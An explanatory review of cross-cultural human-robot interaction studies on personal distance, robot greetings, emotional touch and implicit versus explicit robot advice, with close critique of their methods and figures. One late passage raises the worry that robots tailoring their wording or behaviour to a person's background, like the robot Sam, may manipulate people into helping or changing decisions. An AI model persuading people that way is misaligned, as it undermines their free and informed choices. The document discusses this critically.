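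Screens can also affect distance. If a camera's 90° view is shown on a laptop that fills only 30° of the operator's field of vision, a person 1 m from the camera looks as small as a person about 3.7 m away would look in person. An operator who judges distance by apparent size will drive too close. This may partly explain a result in *Keeping social distance in a classroom while interacting via a telepresence robot*, a pilot by researchers in Tallinn in which 24 people acted out 36 situations with real telepresence robots. Those who were present through a robot, particularly women, chose shorter distances than normal.

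So operators could all drive the robot closer than they would stand themselves and still differ by country. In an online study, participants in one country might also use smaller screens than those in the other, which could create a difference unrelated to manners.

### Whose distance the robot should keep

Suppose Dana prefers to talk at 80 cm and drives a telepresence robot up to Ravi, who prefers 110 cm. Ravi steps back 30 cm. Dana now finds the distance too great and drives the robot forward, so Ravi steps back again. The same thing can happen between two people in a room, but they can see each other's feet. Dana may see only Ravi's face and not know that Ravi has reached the wall.

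*My Telepresence, My Culture?* discusses what its findings mean for automating this kind of driving. The obvious method is to have software copy recordings of human operators, but it would copy their preferences too. If most of the operators come from one country, the software will keep that country's distances wherever the robot goes, and more data from the same operators won't correct this.

It would make more sense to give priority to the bystander, who shares a room with the robot. The robot could treat the bystander's preferred distance as a minimum and leave the operator free to stay farther away. It usually can't tell the bystander's nationality, and an office in Boston contains people from many places, but it can detect when somebody steps back and then stay where it is. The operator is also a participant and may feel shut out of a conversation held at 110 cm. However, Ravi's only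 remedy for a robot that stands too close is to back away, whereas Dana can make up for the extra distance by turning up the volume or zooming in.

Bystanders may also judge the operator by what the robot does. *Blame my telepresence robot* examines how people judge a remote operator after a robot invades their personal space, depending on whether they attribute the intrusion to the operator or to the robot. When the two share control, the bystander may not be able to tell which of them chose to come so close. If the operator, Dana, is from another country, the bystander, Ravi, might also think that she chose a distance that is polite there.

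### What a picture leaves out

Picture ratings can show whether people recognise a rule, such as keeping out of intimate space, and which arrangements they find worse than others. They are a less reliable guide to how many centimetres a robot should leave. On a screen where 3 m of floor takes up 15 cm, a 20 cm difference in the room is 1 cm in the picture. Participants can easily tell which robot is nearer without having a sense of how near either would be in person.

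The people in Joosse and colleagues' survey were also judging an approach to somebody else. They may have imagined themselves in the family, or judged how robots should behave around families in general. An American could think it inappropriate for a robot to come within 60 cm of a stranger's child, but not mind a robot coming that close to them in a shop. The difference between Chinese and American ratings may therefore reflect different views about manners rather than different levels of discomfort.

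A view from above also hides the robot's height and most of what makes it alarming. The picture is still, whereas the distance that people allow a real robot depends partly on how fast it approaches. Human groups normally shift to make room for a newcomer, but the family in the picture can't.

Some of the missing factors have measurable effects even in virtual reality. In *The Influence of Robot Descriptions and Distraction on Proxemics* (2025), people who thought the robot was heavier felt less safe near it. Discomfort was highest when participants faced simultaneous distractions and lowest when they had none. Somebody rating pictures at a desk has fewer distractions than a parent with luggage and a tired child.

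Simulations work for some questions. Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2019), in *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities*, compared how well people understood a robot's guidance when the robot was virtual, on a remote link or physically in the room. All but one set of conditions gave similar results, and people's comments on the robots were much the same. An arrow that points left means the same thing on a screen as in a corridor, but comfort depends on what the robot could do to the person next to it, and a robot on a screen can't do anything to them.

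Screens may also shift distances by different amounts in different countries, which would distort comparisons between them. People can feel more uneasy around virtual robots than physical ones and keep them farther away, whereas the telepresence operators in Tallinn came closer than normal. Iandolo and colleagues' laptop test reversed the order of countries that Hall's scheme implies. If people in one country are more used to video games or find virtual figures more convincing, a screen could create a difference between countries or hide one.

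Researchers could check the online results by inviting perhaps 30 of the participants in each country to stand in front of a real robot and stop it when it came too close. If the people who rated the near pictures highly also let the robot come nearer, and the countries differed in the same direction as they did online, the online results would be a reasonable guide to the rest of the sample.

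## Robots that greet Egyptians, Japanese and Germans

A greeting involves distance, touch and respect. People who shake hands have to stand within arm's reach, while people who bow need more room and don't touch. Either greeting can be too formal or too familiar for the relationship. Researchers from Waseda University in Tokyo and their partners ran two experiments on how a humanoid robot should greet people. In the first, Egyptians and Japanese judged a robot with Japanese manners and a robot with Arab ones. In the second, a robot started with Japanese greetings and revised them as Germans corrected it.

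### One robot with two sets of manners

In *Cross-cultural study on human-robot greeting interaction* (2013), Trovato, Zecca and colleagues showed 61 people in Egypt and Japan a recording made to look like a live video call to a laboratory in Tokyo, and nobody noticed that it wasn't live. A Japanese student introduced KOBIAN, a human-sized humanoid, and an Arabic-speaking student introduced AL-BIAN, the same robot in different colours. Participants saw both robots, in random order.

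| | KOBIAN | AL-BIAN |
|---|---|---|
| Hello | Bows and says "Konnichi wa" | Raises a hand and says "Alsalamo alikum" |
| Introduction | English with a Japanese accent | English with an Arabic accent |
| Goodbye | Bows and says "Otsukaresama desu", a phrase between colleagues at the end of a working day | Puts a hand on its heart, nods and says "Alsalamo alikum" |

Since both robots were on a screen, the experiment tested only their manners.

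The researchers grouped participants by nationality and familiarity with the other culture. Eighteen Japanese and 18 Egyptians had no experience of the other culture. Another 12 Japanese and 13 Egyptians had some connection with it, such as a visit to the country or an interest in its language.

Participants rated each robot on five-point scales for likeability, perceived safety and "cultural closeness", and said at the end which they preferred. To measure discomfort, the researchers first tried electrodes that detect frowning, but the readings were unreliable and the electrodes were uncomfortable. Instead, one experimenter noted smiles, frowns and head shakes while another timed how quickly participants returned a greeting. The experimenter taking notes also ran the video and knew which robot was on screen, so their expectations could have influenced the notes.

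People with no experience of the other culture preferred the robot that matched their own and showed fewer signs of discomfort with it. The 18 Egyptians in this group made about 15 negative expressions or movements in response to KOBIAN and only one to AL-BIAN. The 18 Japanese made about six in response to KOBIAN and 14 to AL-BIAN. Some Japanese participants called AL-BIAN suspicious, cold or scary, words that nobody used about KOBIAN.

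People who knew something of the other culture mostly fell between these two groups, and the Japanese among them rated the two robots almost equally close to their own culture. A robot that relied only on nationality would have been wrong about many of them. But many had chosen to learn about the other culture, so the result doesn't show that exposure to foreign manners makes people come to like those manners.

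Results on the other measures were less consistent. Three of the four groups, including the Japanese participants who knew something about the Middle East, found AL-BIAN more likeable. Perceived safety didn't change significantly after participants met either robot.

Few people greeted either robot back. Japanese participants with no experience of the Middle East returned 75% of the Japanese student's greetings, 21% of KOBIAN's, 18% of the Arabic-speaking student's and 4% of AL-BIAN's. Familiar manners made a reply more likely, but most people didn't feel obliged to answer a machine, and a common explanation was that nobody would think it rude to ignore one.

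### Gesture or language

The two robots differed in gesture, greeting words and accent, so the overall preference can't show which of these mattered. Participants also rated each of these features separately. In the table below, a positive number means AL-BIAN scored higher and a negative number means KOBIAN did.

| Group | Cultural closeness | Gesture | Greeting words | English speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
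| Japanese, no experience of the Middle East | −0.61 | −0.56 | −0.72 | −0.11 |
| Japanese, some connection | −0.04 | +0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Egyptians, some connection | +0.25 | +0.22 | +0.08 | +0.77 |
| Egyptians, no experience of Japan | +0.51 | +0.17 | +0.56 | +1.39 |

Speech seems to have mattered much more than gesture to Egyptians with no experience of Japan. Their average difference was 0.17 for gesture, or about three points in total across 18 people, and eight times as large for spoken English. Gesture and greeting words mattered about equally to the equivalent Japanese group. Three of the four groups rated AL-BIAN's English higher, so its voice may have been clearer. That could also explain why those groups found it more likeable.

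Trovato and colleagues argue that language can't explain everything, because only 42% of the reasons people gave for their preference concerned language or being easy to understand. But they counted familiarity as a separate reason, and a robot that speaks your language is also likely to feel familiar. They also cite a Japanese woman who rated both robots a neutral 3 on every scale and still chose KOBIAN, but KOBIAN was the robot that spoke Japanese, so language could explain her choice too.

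People's reactions to the students who introduced the robots are better evidence. The students used the same words of greeting and the same gestures as the robots, yet the 18 Egyptians with no experience of Japan made only about two negative expressions or movements in response to the Japanese student, compared with 15 in response to KOBIAN. So an unfamiliar greeting wasn't enough to make people frown when it came from a person. However, some of the frowns at KOBIAN may also have come from the effort of following its introduction in accented English.

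A cleaner test would swap the gestures, so that one robot bows while speaking Arabic and another puts its hand on its heart while speaking Japanese. *Development of culturally-adaptive non-verbal communication capabilities for humanoid robots* (Trovato, 2014) suggests this as a possible follow-up. Until someone runs that test, the 2013 results are stronger evidence for giving a robot the local language than for giving it the local gestures.

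### A robot that starts with Japanese greetings

The team's next robot chose its own greetings. In *A Novel Greeting Selection System for a Culture-Adaptive Humanoid Robot*, Trovato, Zecca and colleagues (2015) tested the system on ARMAR-IIIb, a humanoid at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. All the participants were German, and the Japanese data came from published studies of how Japanese people greet one another.

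The robot had five gestures: a bow, a nod, a raised hand, a handshake and a hug. (The researchers dropped kissing because ARMAR-IIIb has no mouth.) It chose among them according to four features of the context:

- the participant's sex
- the place: private, public or a workplace
- the relationship: close, acquainted or unknown
- the participant's rank relative to the robot: inferior, equal or superior

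These features make 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 possible contexts. The words of greeting came from a separate table, which used the time of day instead of the participant's sex.

The published studies didn't cover every context. A study of greetings between men and women might not record anyone's rank, for example. To fill the gaps, the researchers used a method called naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent and multiplies their probabilities:

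score(greeting) = P(sex | greeting) × P(place | greeting) × P(relationship | greeting) × P(rank | greeting)

Each term is the probability of that feature given the greeting. If 70% of bows in the data were between strangers but only 10% of handshakes were, meeting a stranger would favour a bow over a handshake by seven to one before the program considered the other features. The program gave less weight to data with missing features.

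Each encounter then went as follows:

1. An operator entered the context, such as a male stranger of equal rank in a public place.
2. The program looked up the weight of each gesture in that context, or calculated it with the formula if the context was new.
3. The robot made the gesture with the highest weight.
4. The participant rated how appropriate it was from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 raised the gesture's weight, and a 1 or 2 lowered it.
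5. After a rating of 3 or below, the participant named a better gesture, and the program raised its weight. The participant also named a context that would suit the robot's gesture, or said that it was never appropriate, which lowered its weight everywhere.
6. The program rescaled the weights to add up to 1 and used the new table for the next encounter.

One person's opinion could change the table a lot. Trovato, Do and colleagues, in *A novel culture-dependent gesture selection system for a humanoid robot*, give the rule for updating a weight:

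new weight = old weight × (1 + r × l)

Here r runs from −1 for the worst rating to +1 for the best, and l is a learning factor that starts at about 0.78 for the first participant in a context and shrinks with each later one, so early opinions count most. A gesture that the participant suggests gets an r of 1.

Suppose a bow has a weight of 0.6 in some context, a handshake has 0.2, and the other gestures share the remaining 0.2. The first participant rates the bow 1 and suggests a handshake. The bow falls to 0.13 and the handshake rises to 0.36. After rescaling, the handshake has 0.52 and the bow 0.19, so the robot shakes hands with the next person it meets in that context. The robot learns quickly this way, but it also learns the first participant's tastes if they are unusual.

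### What 30 encounters changed

The learning stopped after 30 encounters with 18 people, some of whom returned in a different role, for instance as an acquaintance rather than a stranger. The researchers needed more staging to create differences in rank. According to Trovato's thesis, they made some participants the robot's superior by showing them that it was a puppet they could switch off. They made some students its inferior by telling them that a professor was watching through its cameras, which probably doesn't feel like meeting a boss.

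By the end, the robot's first choice was a bow in far fewer contexts and a handshake in many more. Hugs, which weren't the first choice in any context at the start, appeared after some participants asked for them. The Japanese table had divided greetings strictly by how well people knew each other, and this pattern disappeared. The main spoken greeting lost was "Vielen Dank für Ihre Mühe" ("thank you for your effort"), which Germans don't use as a greeting. It is a literal translation of the Japanese workplace phrase.

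The robot kept bows for some contexts. Germans may have accepted them there, or the robot may have had too little feedback to remove them, since 30 encounters can't cover 54 contexts. Every encounter took place in the laboratory, so the researchers never tested private places.

To check whether the robot had become more German, Trovato and colleagues built another table from published German data. The robot's final table was closer to the German table, with a score of 0.324, than to the Japanese table it started from, with a score of 0.636 (a lower score means a closer match). But the researchers didn't compare the Japanese and German tables with each other, so we can't tell from these scores how much closer to the German data the robot had moved. If the two tables were fairly similar to begin with, the robot could have moved a long way from the Japanese data without getting any nearer to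 the German data.

This is still one of the few direct tests of adapting a robot's behaviour from one group to suit another. It shows that a few dozen corrections can replace many of the starting choices, but not whether Germans who hadn't helped to train the robot would like the new greetings better. To test that, Trovato proposes having new German participants meet the robot with either the trained or the untrained table. He also points out that training a separate table for each person would help to distinguish cultural learning from individual taste.

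### Whether to copy the local greeting

The 2013 experiment gives some support to matching a robot's manners to its users. *S.E.A.G.R* (Hussain, Bhura and colleagues, 2026) presents a conference robot that does this by looking up a person's nationality from their badge. It bows to Japanese people, makes a namaste gesture to Indians, offers a handshake to Germans, Americans and Brazilians, and gives people from the United Arab Emirates a spoken greeting. If it doesn't recognise a badge, or the person has none, it nods, says a few words and keeps a cautious distance.

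The designers warn that a bow or namaste from a machine that doesn't look human may seem patronising. They haven't yet tested the robot with users, so there is no evidence that the greetings work or that the warning is right.

In the earlier experiment, Trovato and colleagues suspected that people would judge a copy of their own greeting more strictly, because a Japanese person would notice a bow at the wrong angle. But Japanese participants with no experience of the Middle East rated KOBIAN's bow 0.44 points higher than the Japanese student's, while the equivalent Egyptians rated AL-BIAN's gesture 0.44 points lower than the Arabic-speaking student's. The researchers drew no conclusion from these small differences.

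KOBIAN also bowed to everybody. If a robot bows to one guest and offers the next a hand, guests can see that it is treating them differently by nationality, which might bother even someone who doesn't mind being bowed to. Neither experiment tested whether it does.

A handshake also poses a problem because it requires touch. Some people refuse it on religious grounds, even though it isn't meant to comfort anyone as an emotional touch is. *Facts From Fiction*, an article in the Muslim magazine *Review of Religions*, explains that a Muslim would be uncomfortable shaking hands with someone of the opposite sex outside the close family. Not all Muslims follow this rule.

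Refusing a handshake can lead to being denied citizenship. DW's *German citizenship denied for refusal to shake woman's hand* (2020) reports that a Lebanese doctor who had lived in Germany since 2002 passed the naturalisation test but wouldn't shake hands with the female official handing over his citizenship. A court in Baden-Württemberg ruled against him. According to the NZ Herald, the judges called the handshake a greeting that exists "irrespective of social status or sex". Opinio Juris' *The German, the Other and the Handshake* (2020) adds that he had promised his wife, a German Muslim, not to greet other women this way. Conflict of Laws' *No handshake, no citizenship* describes a similar 2018 ruling by France's Council of State against an Algerian-born woman who refused to shake a male official's hand.

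The German case shows that nationality can be a bad guide to how someone wants to be greeted. The conference robot has no entry for Lebanon, so it would have greeted the doctor with a nod, but it would have offered him a handshake if he had won his case and registered as a German.

It's unclear whether people who avoid handshakes with the opposite sex would apply the rule to a machine, or whether a male or female voice would make a difference. The researchers in the German experiment didn't test this, because they treated every encounter as one between members of the same sex. In a doctoral thesis, Ahmed (2025) describes research on religion and attitudes to touch as limited and often outdated.

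Offering an unwanted handshake is a worse mistake than nodding to someone who would have liked a handshake. Someone who wants a handshake can hold out a hand, but someone who doesn't want to touch the robot has to refuse, perhaps in front of colleagues. A care robot that starts from national defaults has time to recover from a poor first greeting, but a robot at a conference may meet each person only once.

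It therefore makes sense for a robot to start with a nod and a few words in the local language, and to shake hands only if the person offers. Hussain and colleagues suggest a similar two-step greeting for places where people don't wear badges, and also propose letting people choose their greeting when they register. Some people may find a robot a little cold if it never offers its hand. But the Germans in Karlsruhe kept to their own way of greeting whatever ARMAR-IIIb did, and answered a bow with a nod or a raised hand. A robot that watched for these responses would learn each person's preference without guessing from their nationality.

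## Emotional touch judged by Chinese and Belgian participants

When a robot strokes someone's forearm to express sympathy, the person may not recognize the stroke as sympathy, or may understand it and still not want it. Both reactions could depend on how people touch one another where that person grew up.

### How often people touch those close to them

*Affective Interpersonal Touch in Close Relationships* (Sorokowska, Saluja and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 14,478 people in 45 countries in 2016 and 2017. Participants looked at icons of four kinds of touch (embracing, stroking, kissing and hugging) and said whether they had used each one in the past week with their partner, a female friend, a male friend and their youngest child. The analysis covered only people who had met the person in question that week.

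| Touched in the past week | Belgium | China |
|---|---|---|
| Partner, in any of the four ways | 99% | 57% |
| Female friend, in any of the four ways | 92% | 56% |
| Male friend, in any of the four ways | 84% | 46% |
| Female friend, by kissing | 75% | 5% |
| Female friend, by stroking | 21% | 29% |

Overall, Belgians touched their friends much more than Chinese people did. They kissed their friends far more, but Chinese people stroked theirs slightly more, and stroking is the kind of touch a robot's hand could most easily manage. A single scale from non-contact to contact cultures can't describe both differences.

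The Chinese figure for partners may be too low. Only 24% of the Chinese participants who answered about a child had touched the child that week, against at least 85% in every other country, and they were on average ten years younger than participants elsewhere. The percentages imply that about 215 people in China answered about a child, almost as many as the roughly 225 who answered about a partner. Some of them probably had no children and answered no to every question, and people without partners may have done the same. The figures for friends are more reliable, since nearly everybody has friends. The published table also has impossible figures for the Netherlands, where 62% had touched a partner in any of the four ways but 80% had hugged one.

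Sorokowska and colleagues found only partial support for Hall's division. For instance, 76% of Swedes had touched a male friend, compared with an average of 63% across countries, even though Swedes are supposed to be reserved. Country accounted for 24% of the variation in how many kinds of touch people used with a partner, about 14% with friends and 7% with a child. Most of the variation was therefore among people in the same country, as with personal space.

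People's relationship with whoever is touching them can affect where they accept touch far more than their country does. In *Cross-cultural similarity in relationship-specific social touching* (Suvilehto et al., 2019), 255 Japanese and 386 British people coloured in the parts of their body that each person they knew was welcome to touch. Country explained 0.4% of the variation in the size of the coloured area, while the strength of the emotional bond explained 8.6% and the pleasantness of that person's touch explained 11.3%. In both countries, people generally let strangers touch only their hands. If people treat a new robot as a stranger, they may not want it to touch even their forearm.

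### Touches written by a language model

In *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction* (2025), Ren and Belpaeme tested whether large language models can adapt emotional touch to a culture. In their earlier *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), they had assumed that participants from northern Europe and Asia mostly came from low-contact cultures. The survey figures for Belgium and China are a reason to consider the two countries separately.

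The researchers used three older OpenAI models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They instructed each model to play a person or a humanoid robot expressing an emotion only by touching a bare arm between the elbow and the hand. The instructions specified a Chinese context, a Belgian context or neither. For anger, the output included a swift slap to the back of the hand for Belgium and a quick, firm drag down the arm for China.

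There were 12 emotions:

- anger, fear, happiness, sadness, disgust and surprise, which the psychologist Paul Ekman considered basic
- love, gratitude and sympathy, which are directed at other people
- embarrassment, pride and envy, which are more about oneself

The 90 participants were 36 Chinese, 36 Belgians and 18 people with no specified culture. Each read 36 descriptions of touch, three for each emotion, and imagined the scene. Half read about a robot touching a person and half about a person touching a robot. For each description, they chose the emotion the touch expressed, or "none of these", and then marked the touch as appropriate, inappropriate or maybe.

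Half of the participants from each country read touches written for China, and the other half read touches written for Belgium. This crossed design helps rule out explanations such as Belgians being less careful or having more trouble with the questionnaire, which was in English for everyone. Either problem should make Belgians do worse than Chinese participants on both sets of touches, not just the Chinese ones.

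### Which emotions people recognised

The table gives the average number of right answers per person, calculated from the published accuracy for each emotion. Someone choosing at random from the 13 options would get about 2.8 out of 36.

| Touches written for | Readers | Right answers out of 36 | Emotions recognised above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Chinese | 8.9 | 6 of 12 |
| China | Belgian | 3.7 | 1 of 12 |
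| Belgium | Belgian | 7.4 | 6 of 12 |
| Belgium | Chinese | 3.9 | 2 of 12 |
| No particular culture | Unspecified | 8.1 | 6 of 12 |

Chinese and Belgian participants both did about twice as well on touches written for their own culture, so neither nationality was simply worse at the task. Three of the groups recognised the same six emotions: anger, fear, surprise, love, gratitude and sympathy. Nobody did well on embarrassment, pride or envy.

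Ren and Belpaeme's text and table of results differ on which emotions were recognised by the Chinese participants who judged Belgian touches. The text says anger and love, while the table shows anger and fear, with love identified correctly only 2% of the time. The numbers above follow the table, although for some touches the answer it lists as most common has fewer votes than the correct answer must have had. The counts would be consistent if the researchers had accidentally swapped some of the results for the two mismatched groups. Even then, one of these groups would have recognised one emotion and the other group would have recognised two.

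"Recognised" is also too strong a word, because the tests compared people's accuracy with random guessing, and people don't spread their answers evenly over 13 options. Chinese participants reading Chinese touches answered "anger" for 27 of the 54 anger touches and 24 of the 54 disgust touches. They answered "love" for 27 of the love touches and 20 of the happiness touches. They may have been distinguishing rough touches from gentle ones and then picking the most obvious emotion for each kind. If a robot used these touches to express happiness, people would quite often think it was expressing love.

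The touches written for no particular culture were about as easy to read as the tailored ones. Tailoring might therefore help only a little when the robot is right about someone's culture and make touches much harder to read when it's wrong. But no group of Chinese or Belgian participants read the untailored touches, so the two kinds can't be compared directly.

The steep drop for mismatched readers could have another cause. The researchers told the models to explain how each touch took the cultural context into account, but don't specify whether participants saw these explanations. If they did, a Belgian who read that a touch reflected Chinese customs might have been quicker to answer "none of these", a common answer in the mismatched groups.

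### Which touches people thought appropriate

Ren and Belpaeme let participants call a touch "appropriate" if it would be acceptable in at least one situation. Even by this low standard, participants chose "appropriate" for only 45% of the touches by a robot and 56% of the touches by a person. The next table shows the share they marked as inappropriate.

| Touches written for | Readers | Robot touches person | Person touches robot |
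|---|---|---|---|
| China | Chinese | 29% | 12% |
| China | Belgian | 40% | 19% |
| Belgium | Belgian | 29% | 12% |
| Belgium | Chinese | 35% | 30% |
| No particular culture | Unspecified | 27% | 10% |

Overall, participants marked 32% of touches as inappropriate when a robot touched a person, compared with 17% when a person touched a robot. One sentence in the paper reverses this result, but the table, abstract and conclusion all report more objections to the robot's touch.

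Participants also objected more to touches written for the other culture, by about 8 percentage points when the robot touched the person and 12 when the person touched the robot. In most groups, who touched whom mattered more than which culture the touch was written for.

Nationality on its own made almost no difference to how often participants rejected a robot's touch. Chinese and Belgian participants each rejected 95 of the 324 touches written for their own culture. Across both sets of touches, Chinese participants rejected 32% and Belgians 34%. If people wanted the same touch from robots as they share with friends, the Belgians should have rejected far fewer than the Chinese participants did.

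The evidence for an effect of direction, meaning whether the robot touches or is touched, is stronger than the evidence for an effect of culture. Forty-five people judged touches by a robot and another 45 judged touches of one, and the difference went the same way in all five groups. But each percentage in the table comes from only nine people, three for each of three series of 36 touches. One participant who marked everything as inappropriate could add 11 points to their group's figure, which is about the size of the gap between Belgian and Chinese participants' ratings of the Chinese touches. The researchers' statistical tests also treated all the answers as independent, so they overstate how certain the cultural difference is.

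The touches behind the 32% figure included slaps and pinches meant to express anger, which a care robot has no reason to use, so the figure should not be read as the share of people who would object to a comforting pat. However, some participants also objected to touches they read as love, such as fingertips running lightly from the elbow towards the hand.

Participants in this study read a sentence and imagined an arm, without being touched. In another paper, *Touched by ChatGPT* (2025), Ren and Belpaeme used a sleeve with a 5 × 5 grid of small motors to turn a language model's output into ten-second patterns of vibration on the skin. The sleeve produced a physical sensation, but not the touch of a robot's hand.

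Being stroked by a machine can be pleasant. In *Delivery of pleasant stroke touch via robot in older adults*, a robot and a hidden human each stroked participants' backs, but participants believed it was always the robot. Younger and older people both preferred a speed of 8.5 cm per second to 2.6 cm per second, whether the robot or the human was stroking them. People who volunteer for such an experiment are presumably more open to being stroked by a robot than most. Still, people who dislike a robot's touch when it is described to them may not dislike it when they feel it.

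### Touch that a task requires

Emotional touch is the hardest kind for a robot to justify, because no practical task requires it, unlike holding a person's wrist to take their temperature.

Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo, in *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver* (2022), showed 163 people in the United States videos of a robot with a patient. In one scene, the robot took the patient's temperature, and in the other it comforted him about his migraines. Some participants saw versions in which it also held his wrist in the first scene and patted his arm in the second. They rated how appropriate each touch was on a scale from 1 to 9, and the averages were 7.3 for holding his wrist and 4.5 for patting his arm. Several called the pat "creepy".

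This gap is about 1.3 standard deviations, which is large. It appeared with both robots in the study: Nao, a small humanoid, and Stretch, a plain wheeled machine with an arm. But the touches differed in movement as well as purpose, since one was a pat and the other a grip on the wrist.

In an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, a robot nurse called Cody actually touched the participants. It wiped their arms and told them either that it was cleaning the arm or that it was comforting them. According to Mazursky and colleagues, people responded better when told it was cleaning, although the physical sensation was the same. *The persuasive power of robot touch* reports that they found the cleaning more enjoyable and more necessary. This is the best evidence here that purpose matters, but everyone was told one purpose or the other, and the experiment did not compare countries.

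People can dislike a robot's touch even when it has a useful purpose. *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* reviews studies in which people accepted robots that fetched things or measured blood pressure but were unenthusiastic about tasks involving physical contact or social interaction. Measuring blood pressure also involves contact, so people may be objecting to intimacy rather than to all touch. In *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults*, a survey of 235 people, acceptance also depended strongly on the task.

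### Physical work with people from three cultural groups

*Cultural Influences on Human-Robot Interaction*, a University of Waterloo thesis, compares Western, Middle Eastern and Chinese participants who worked physically with robots. In the first of its two studies, they worked with TALOS, a humanoid, and MOVO, which isn't humanoid. Western and Chinese participants responded more positively to TALOS, while Middle Eastern participants were more cautious and less comfortable. Heart rate and skin measurements suggested that all three groups were more stressed during collaborative tasks than during independent ones. Physical effort and concentration can also raise both measures, so the work may have caused the increase rather than the robot's closeness.

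The second study used Sawyer, an industrial robot arm. Participants believed that the arm worked by itself in one session and that a person controlled it in the other. Apart from a staged mistake in one session, it behaved identically in both. Most people preferred the arm they thought was autonomous, but they forgave mistakes more readily when they thought a person was in control, often blaming the operator. Middle Eastern participants were again more cautious, and their signs of stress took longer to fade after a mistake.

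Middle Eastern participants were the least at ease working close to a robot, although Hall's classification of Arabs as a contact culture might suggest the opposite. "Middle Eastern" and "Western" are very broad categories, however, and the thesis describes many of the differences as tendencies. Participants may also have been wary of the technology in general, which has little to do with touch.

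### Purpose or culture

The evidence so far suggests that a touch's purpose matters more than its cultural fit. Mazursky and colleagues' two scenes differed by about 1.3 standard deviations in how appropriate people found the touch. In Ren and Belpaeme's study, writing a robot's touch for the wrong culture raised the share of "inappropriate" judgements from 29% to 37%. If those judgements reflect an underlying scale of acceptability that is normally distributed, that is a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations. The comparison is crude, since one experiment used videos of a patient and the other used descriptions that included slaps. But the difference is large enough that limiting a care robot to touches a task needs is better supported than adjusting its comforting strokes to a patient's nationality.

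What counts as a task could still depend on culture. A hand on the shoulder may be part of a nurse's job in one hospital and an intrusion in another. Some rules also apply to touch that isn't meant to express affection; for example, some people refuse handshakes on religious grounds. *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction*, a review, concludes that it's still unclear how and in which contexts culture affects whether people accept robots that combine speech with touch.

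Repeating the experiment with Cody in two countries would allow the effects of stated purpose and country to be compared. The robot would wipe everyone's arm in the same way, but researchers would tell half the people in each country that it was cleaning their arm and the other half that it was comforting them. If the effect of purpose is 1.3 standard deviations, about ten people per group would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the countries would take about 400 people in each country, far more than any of these robot studies had.

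## Robots that give advice and criticism, directly or indirectly

A robot can intrude on people with its words as well as its touch. In Brown and Levinson's terms, advice threatens the listener's freedom to decide, and criticism threatens their wish for approval. The designer of a robot that gives either has to choose how directly to word it.

People often assume that people in East Asia prefer hints and people in the West prefer plain speech. The idea goes back to another of Edward Hall's distinctions, between high-context cultures, where listeners infer much of the meaning from the situation, and low-context cultures, where speakers put most of it into words. In this scheme, China and Korea count as high-context, and Germany and the United States as low-context.

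### Hints from a robot adviser

In *Effects of communication style and culture on ability to accept recommendations from robots* (2009), Rau, Li and Li had 16 Chinese and 16 German participants make decisions with advice from a small Lego robot, which recommended options either explicitly or implicitly. According to *Social Robots on a Global Stage* (Lim, Rooksby and Cross, 2020), a review of 50 studies of culture and robots, the Chinese participants liked the implicit style more than the Germans did and were more likely to accept implicit recommendations. Compared with the Germans, they also found the robots more likeable, trustworthy and credible.

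The Chinese participants may have been more accepting of hints because they were readier to take any advice from a robot, so their higher acceptance doesn't by itself show that hinting suits them. The Chinese ratings in Joosse and colleagues' survey may likewise have a more general cause. Wording matters differently in the two countries only if the gap between them changes with the wording, which statisticians call an interaction. The difference in preferred style suggests an interaction, but the higher ratings for likeability and trust might only mean that the Chinese participants liked the robot better whatever it said.

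With 16 people per country, the two averages had to differ by about 0.7 standard deviations to reach significance. Significant differences in an experiment this small tend to overestimate the true difference.

In *When in Rome*, Wang, Rau and colleagues (2010) compared Chinese and American participants on a much larger scale, with 320 people in 160 teams according to Lim and colleagues' review. They measured participants' attitudes to the robot and how often people changed a decision after hearing its recommendation. Switching from explicit to implicit recommendations clearly did more to make Chinese participants change their decisions than it did for Americans.

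In both experiments, hints from a robot worked better, relative to plain advice, with Chinese participants than with Western ones. Overall, the Chinese participants viewed the robot more favourably than the Germans did in the 2009 experiment, but less favourably than the Americans did in the 2010 one. Wang and colleagues found that the Chinese participants in the 2010 experiment relied less on the robot's advice as a result. A robot that hints may therefore still persuade fewer people in China than a plain-spoken robot does in the United States.

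*Responsiveness to robots* (Wang, Rau and colleagues, 2009), an earlier experiment with only Chinese participants, also found that people responded more to robots that spoke implicitly. But Rau co-wrote all three papers, so they are not independent confirmations. In *Explicit, Neutral, or Implicit*, Sanoubari and Young, from another laboratory, showed Indian and American participants a short video of three humanoid robots interacting and asked them to judge how suitable the robots were for a range of tasks. They report a link between culture and preferred style for one task, caring for older adults, which is weak support because they tested several tasks.

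Adherence is also a questionable goal, since people who change their minds because the wording suits them haven't necessarily made a better decision. *Good Robot Design or Machiavellian?* describes a similar worry about a robot called Sam. Passers-by helped Sam for longer when it adapted to their background. Its designers first counted this as a success but later began to question it.

### What a hint leaves out

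"Implicit" covers more than politeness, as the scripts in a later experiment show. In *Effects of communication styles on acceptance of recommendations in intercultural collaboration*, Li, Rau and colleagues (2014) reused Wang and colleagues' task but replaced the robot with a supposed human adviser who sent text messages. Participants planned an environmentally friendly chicken coop for a campus. They made six choices, such as the breed of chicken and the type of bedding, then read the adviser's recommendations and made their final choices.

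On bedding, the explicit adviser wrote "We should choose Pine shavings" and explained that they were denser and would protect the eggs better. The implicit adviser wrote only that "the lower density bedding may cause problem in protecting the eggs". This hint doesn't name a product, so the reader has to work out which bedding is less dense. It also describes a loss, while the explicit advice describes a benefit. Someone who ignores the hint may have rejected the advice or may not have recognized it as advice.

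Brown and Levinson would count this as a hint, which is only one of their ways to soften a threat. "Sorry to interfere, but might I suggest pine shavings?" is just as clear as the explicit version and much more polite. A designer therefore can't infer from a preference for hints whether people would also prefer the apologetic version. In many jobs the apologetic version is safer, because nobody has to guess what it means.

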